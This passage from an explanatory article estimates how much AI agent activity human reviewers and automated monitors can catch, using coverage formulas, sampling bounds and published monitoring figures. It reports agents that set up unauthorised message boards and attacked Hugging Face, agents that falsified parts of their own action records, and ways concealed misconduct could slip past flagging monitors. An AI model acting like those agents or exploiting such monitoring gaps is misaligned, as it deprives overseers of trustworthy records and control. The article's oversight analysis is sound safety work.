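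The recall and precision in the last row compare the judge with a human reviewer who had not seen its answers. Precision would probably be lower if hallucinations were rarer. Like audits of content moderators, these comparisons cannot reveal errors that both sides missed.

### What products offer

Developers have described the tools that two systems give reviewers. Magentic-UI lets people edit the agent's plan, watch its browser live, take control of the browser and approve irreversible actions. It also stores screenshots taken at regular intervals, links actions to the relevant screenshots and summarises groups of steps. *UXAgent* (2025), a research system for testing websites, offers a fuller replay. It repeats an agent's actions on the original web pages, highlights whatever the agent clicks and lets the viewer pause.

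In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Approval requests often give people little information to base a decision on. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show only a raw command on a single line, and some products just ask whether to allow "this action". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that product documents can show that a control exists but not that people understand or use it.

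Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect malfunctions, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

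### How incidents in 2026 came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the first message on the agents' main message board to 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

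OpenAI traced the attack to its agents nine days after it began and 12 days after the first message on the board. The victim had made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it. This order suggests, but does not prove, that routine reading of the agents' transcripts did not uncover the attack. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, though this does not show when anyone first noticed.

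An automatic check can catch unwanted behaviour much sooner. Anthropic describes three internal cases in which its classifier stopped an agent before it could take a harmful action. Anthropic chose to publicise these successes, so they do not show how much the classifier misses.

After the July attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, examining about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens (words or pieces of words). At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years.

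The investigators instead had AI agents do most of the reading and pick out passages for people to inspect. They say these agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct seem more innocent. The agents' analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and was also hard to check.

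The transcripts were not completely trustworthy either, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. People filmed by security cameras usually can't edit the footage, but an agent may be able to tamper with the record that a reviewer relies on. The investigators found only small, obvious cases and could not rule out others. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

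## Calculating how much agent activity reviewers can cover

A company that stores agent recordings can estimate how much its reviewers will catch. It first has to compare the hours it records with the hours people can watch:

coverage = reviewers × viewing hours each × playback speed ÷ recorded hours

A hypothetical company runs 200 agents for six hours a day, which produces 1,200 hours of recordings. Its three reviewers each watch recordings for four hours a day at twice normal speed and spend their other four working hours investigating what they find. Together they review 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 hours of recordings a day, or 2% of the total.

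Each reviewer covers eight recorded hours a day, enough to keep up with 1.3 agents. There seems to be no published staffing ratio for agent recordings. Virginia sets a minimum of one prosecutor for every 75 police cameras, but a sheriff's office there expected only about 36 hours of footage a year from each camera, while one of these agents would produce 1,500 hours in 250 working days.

If the reviewers watch a randomly chosen 2% of sessions and notice half of the errors in them, their chance of catching an error that happens once is 1% (coverage times detection rate, or 0.02 × 0.5).

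As with the cashier who steals repeatedly, they have a better chance with an error that keeps happening. For an error in k independent sessions, the formula is

chance of catching it at least once = 1 − (1 − coverage × detection rate)ᵏ

If reviewers have a 1% chance of catching an error in each session where it occurs, their chance of catching it at least once in 100 such sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. On average, they first catch it in the 100th session where it occurs. For a 95% chance of catching it, it has to occur in about 300. A company might accept that many badly formatted spreadsheets, but probably not that many cases of salary details being sent to the wrong person.

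### Changing speed, hours and detection

Each row of this table changes one or two values and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Where the value comes from | Coverage | One-off error caught | Error in 100 sessions caught at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: 2× speed, 4 hours, 50% detection | Speed and hours are assumptions; Donald and colleagues' CCTV viewers detected 50% | 2% | 1% | 63% |
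| 1× speed | Normal playback | 1% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 8× speed | NOAA Fisheries' preferred speed for fishing footage; unchanged detection is an assumption | 8% | 4% | 98% |
| 8× speed, 10% detection | The lower detection rate is an assumption | 8% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 6 hours | Stahl and Carnes' recommended daily limit for fishing footage | 3% | 1.5% | 78% |
| 22% detection | Share of continuity errors that viewers of film clips found | 2% | 0.4% | 36% |
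| 90% detection | Assumption | 2% | 1.8% | 84% |

Raising playback speed from 2× to 8× quadruples coverage, so reviewers find more problems only if the detection rate stays above a quarter of its value at 2×, or 12.5% here. The rate could easily fall below that with agent recordings. At 8×, a page the agent had open for three seconds is on the reviewer's screen for less than half a second, too short to read an email.

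Pausing to read the page reduces coverage. An hour of recording takes 30 minutes to watch at 2×. If reviewers also stop 20 times for 90 seconds each, it takes them an hour, and the team's coverage drops from 2% to 1%.

The 50% detection rate is also uncertain, because the CCTV viewers knew which kinds of behaviour to look for. People who checked Magentic-UI's finished tasks did about as well, but errors were common in those tasks. Reviewers could do worse when errors are much rarer and they haven't been told what kinds to look for.

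### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the company's sessions last 30 minutes each. The agents then complete 2,400 sessions a day, and the team watches 48 of them. After 20 working days, the reviewers have watched 960 of 48,000 sessions and found no errors.

This result is compatible with a surprising number of bad sessions. Let p be the share of all sessions that contain an error, n the number of sessions watched and d the detection rate. Each session in the sample has a probability of pd of revealing an error, so the chance of finding nothing in n sessions is (1 − pd)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

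(1 − pd)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − pd) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

The last step works because ln(1 − pd) is close to −pd when pd is small. With 960 reviewed sessions and a 50% detection rate, the bound is 0.625%, or 300 bad sessions in the month. If reviewers notice only 22% of errors, the bound rises to 1.4%, or about 680 sessions.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true number of bad sessions could be zero. Drug researchers use the same formula without d, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the formula can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. Leaving out d means assuming that the researchers would have noticed every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

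If two of the company's sessions go wrong each day, there are 40 bad sessions in the month. Even though errors happen every day, the team has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of finding none of them that month. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1% of sessions, the reviewers would have to watch 6,000 sessions without finding an error, which would take 125 working days.

Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a country is free of an animal disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* recommends testing 106 randomly chosen herds of cattle, to be 95% confident of finding the disease if at least 3.5% of herds have it. It assumes that the blood test detects 80% of infections, and 3/(106 × 0.8) is indeed 3.5%. The test detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions, 59% in a first field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later field trials. At 59%, negative results from all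 106 herds would rule out only a prevalence above 4.8%.

These methods also assume that every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. Both assumptions usually fail, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). For agents, a session that involves payments may be more likely to go wrong than one that only looks up train times, and a session that crashes before the software saves its recording can't enter the sample.

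Reviewers can catch more errors if the company knows which sessions are riskier. Suppose 80% of errors occur in the 10% of sessions that involve payments or deletions, and reviewers sample only from those. They then cover 24 of 120 hours, or 20%, and catch 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8% of all one-off errors instead of 1%. But they catch none of the errors in the other sessions, and their clean samples provide no evidence about those sessions.

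The conclusion the company should draw from a clean sample also depends on what it had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose it thought there was a 50% chance that 0.625% of sessions were bad and a 50% chance that none were. After the clean month, the chance that 0.625% are bad falls to about 5%. If a recent run of complaints had already made the company 90% sure of that rate, the chance after the clean month would still be 31%.

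### Letting software choose the clips

Software could do the searching for the reviewers. Suppose a program scans all 1,200 hours and flags 600 one-minute clips a day. Watching them at normal speed takes ten of the team's 12 viewing hours. If the program flags 80% of errors (its trigger recall) and the reviewers recognise 90% of the errors in the clips, together they catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all errors.

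Both percentages are assumptions, but a published figure is close to the first. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Anthropic's Claude models assess the safety of their own conversations with users. One model flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed, so the true recall could be lower. Flagging a dangerous request in a chat is also a different task from spotting a wrong click in a recording.

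The same system wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. At that rate, the company's 1,200 hours, or 72,000 one-minute clips, would produce 720 false flags a day. Watching them would take all 12 of the team's viewing hours. If the company doubled its number of agents, it would have to double its reviewers too, or make the program flag fewer clips and accept more misses.

Rarity also remains a problem within the queue. If there are two errors a day, the program flags 1.6 of them on average, so only about 0.3% of the 600 flags are real. Each reviewer watches 200 clips a day and sees a real error about once every two days. If the reviewers missed 30% of the errors in their clips, as people did with the rarest targets in the luggage searches, the team would catch 56% of all errors instead of 72%. Those targets were more than three times as common as errors are in this queue.

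Reviewers also need time to investigate reports. If they wrongly report 2% of the harmless clips, they produce 12 false reports a day alongside one or two real ones. Checking all of these at an hour each would take more than 13 hours, but the three reviewers have only 12 hours a day in total for investigation, so they would have to hurry or leave some reports unchecked.

The company could mix in test clips of staged errors. Thirty a day would take half an hour to watch and raise the share of clips with an error to about 5%. Extra targets helped the students who searched for letters, although the extra targets appeared more often in their search than the test clips would here. The company could also use the test clips to measure how many errors the reviewers recognise, if the staged errors resemble real ones.

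### Comparing the strategies

The table compares four strategies. It assumes that reviewers catch 50% of errors in full recordings and 90% in flagged clips, and that the program flags 80% of the kinds of error it looks for.

| Strategy | Viewing time a day | One-off error the program looks for | One-off error of another kind | Error of another kind in 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch everything at 2× | 600 hours | 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |
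| Watch a random sample at 2× | 12 hours | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Watch flagged clips | 10 hours | 72% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Watch flagged clips and a small random sample | 12 hours | 72% | 0.2% | 15% |

Watching everything would take 150 reviewers. It appears to catch fewer of the errors that the program looks for than reviewing flags does, but only because the table is based on the assumption that people notice a larger share of errors in a flagged minute than in a full recording. If they noticed half of the errors in both cases, watching everything would catch 50% and reviewing flags would catch 40%.

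Reviewing flagged clips still takes much less work per error caught. With two errors a day, three reviewers who sample at random catch one about every 50 working days, which is 150 days of one person's work for each error. Watching everything takes the same amount of work per error, since 150 reviewers would catch one a day. Reviewers of flagged clips would spend about two days of work on each error they catch. Meletis and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of surveillance against the expected cost of what it misses. By that standard, random sampling for one-off errors is worthwhile only if finding one saves the company more than 150 days of a reviewer's pay.

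The small random sample in the last row uses the two viewing hours left after the flags. It will almost never catch a one-off error, but it can reveal a repeated error that nobody thought to program a flag for. If that error occurs in 100 sessions a day, the team has a 96% chance of catching it within 20 working days. The reviewers can then search the other recordings for the same error, and the company can add a flag for it.

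A reviewer can start a question-driven search without watching any recordings if someone else notices the harm. Suppose customers complain about 40% of double payments, and a reviewer with the payment log finds 90% of those. She catches 36% of all double payments, spending perhaps a few minutes on each, but misses the errors that nobody complains about.

Reviewers could also go straight to irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model made these judgments. About half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be different for office work.

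If each of the 200 agents acts once every ten seconds, they take 432,000 actions a day, and 0.8% of those is about 3,500. With 12 hours combined, the three reviewers could spend about 12 seconds on each of the 3,500. They could see that an agent had sent an email, but would rarely have time to work out whether it went to the right person.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The 63% chance of catching a repeated error assumes that a reviewer who misses it once may notice it the next time, but she may not know that it is an error. Suppose reviewers always recognise half of the kinds of error and never recognise the other half. Their average detection rate is still 50%, but the chance of catching an error that occurs in 100 sessions falls to 43%. More repetitions cannot raise it above 50%, and neither can more reviewers with the same knowledge. A reviewer who knows the work, such as an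 accountant for payment sessions, would help more.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose one faulty agent makes the same mistake in all 12 of its sessions in a day. Reviewers who pick sessions at random from all the agents have an 11% chance of catching it. If they spend the same time watching every session from four randomly chosen agents, they have only a 2% chance of choosing the faulty one. Following one agent all day may make its work easier to understand, but it is a poor way to find faulty agents.

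Some errors never appear in the recording, for example because the agent used a program that runs in the background. If a quarter of errors are invisible, and both the flagging program and the reviewers rely on the picture, the team's chance of catching a one-off error falls from 1% to 0.75%, and the 72% for flagged clips falls to 54%. The upper bound from a clean sample applies only to visible errors.

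The 80% trigger recall applies only if the agent isn't trying to hide anything. An agent that misbehaves deliberately might avoid setting off a flag, especially if the model does its own flagging, as in Anthropic's self-assessment system. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, particularly when users deliberately try to get around it. If trigger recall for concealed misconduct is 20%, reviewers catch 18% of it, and a good average catch rate for ordinary mistakes would hide this.

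The company could not find the program's true recall by watching unflagged footage. In this example, the program misses 0.4 errors a day. If the team spent two spare hours a day watching at 2× speed, it would catch one of them about every 1,500 working days, or six years. Staging errors in test sessions is the practical alternative, but it measures recall only for errors the testers can imagine and imitate.

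### How much agents actually run

Data on agent use suggests that 1,200 hours a day is realistic, and that some companies produce far more. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, 300 users would produce 1,200 hours per working day. The actual amount of agent activity could be lower, because users spend some of that time reading and typing instructions, or higher, because one person can run several agents at once.

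There seem to be no published figures on how long whole sessions last. Anthropic has measured turns, which run from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as in the previous autumn. A session can contain many turns, and the user is probably there to see the result of most of them. Hours of unwatched recordings are more likely to come from agents that work unattended.

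One unattended project can fill a review team's schedule for weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked on an AI safety research problem for more than 800 hours in total. The three reviewers in the example would need over 33 working days to watch recordings of all that work once. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

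Anthropic figures published in September 2026 show that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These agents leave transcripts and logs, not screen recordings. But if that many agents ran day and night and each one's screen were recorded, they would produce 720,000 hours of footage a day. Watching it all at the pace in the example would take 90,000 reviewers, and a team of three would cover 0.003%.

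Anthropic relies on software for nearly all of this checking. One monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. Spending one minute on each blocked decision would take people over 11 hours a day, about as long as the invented company's reviewers need for their flags.

A second monitor checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. Further automated review reduces these to about 50 for people to read. That is a manageable number, but 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts are filtered out before anyone sees them. If the monitor flagged 80% of the harmful transcripts, the later filters passed on 70% of those, and people recognised 90% of the harmful ones they received, the process would catch about 50% of all harmful transcripts.

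Outsiders can't calculate the real figure. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with made-up transcripts of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports what share of these its monitor flags but not what share reaches a person. GovAI recommends that companies publish that second share, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

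OpenAI has published less detailed figures. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that the company's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly ten per working day. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but GovAI points out that this is little evidence of the monitor's reliability if employees notice only obvious cases.

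Reviewers can also use software to answer a specific question about a very large archive. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Anthropic discovered that filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months on platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic used one of its models to search all of them for suspicious content, and the model flagged 1,197. Anthropic examined 62 of those closely and found no clear malicious use.

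The search was possible only because the raw conversations still existed. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no monitoring system had received this traffic. A company that calculates coverage from its logs would also leave such sessions out of the recorded hours, so it could report that it monitors 100% of its agents' activity.
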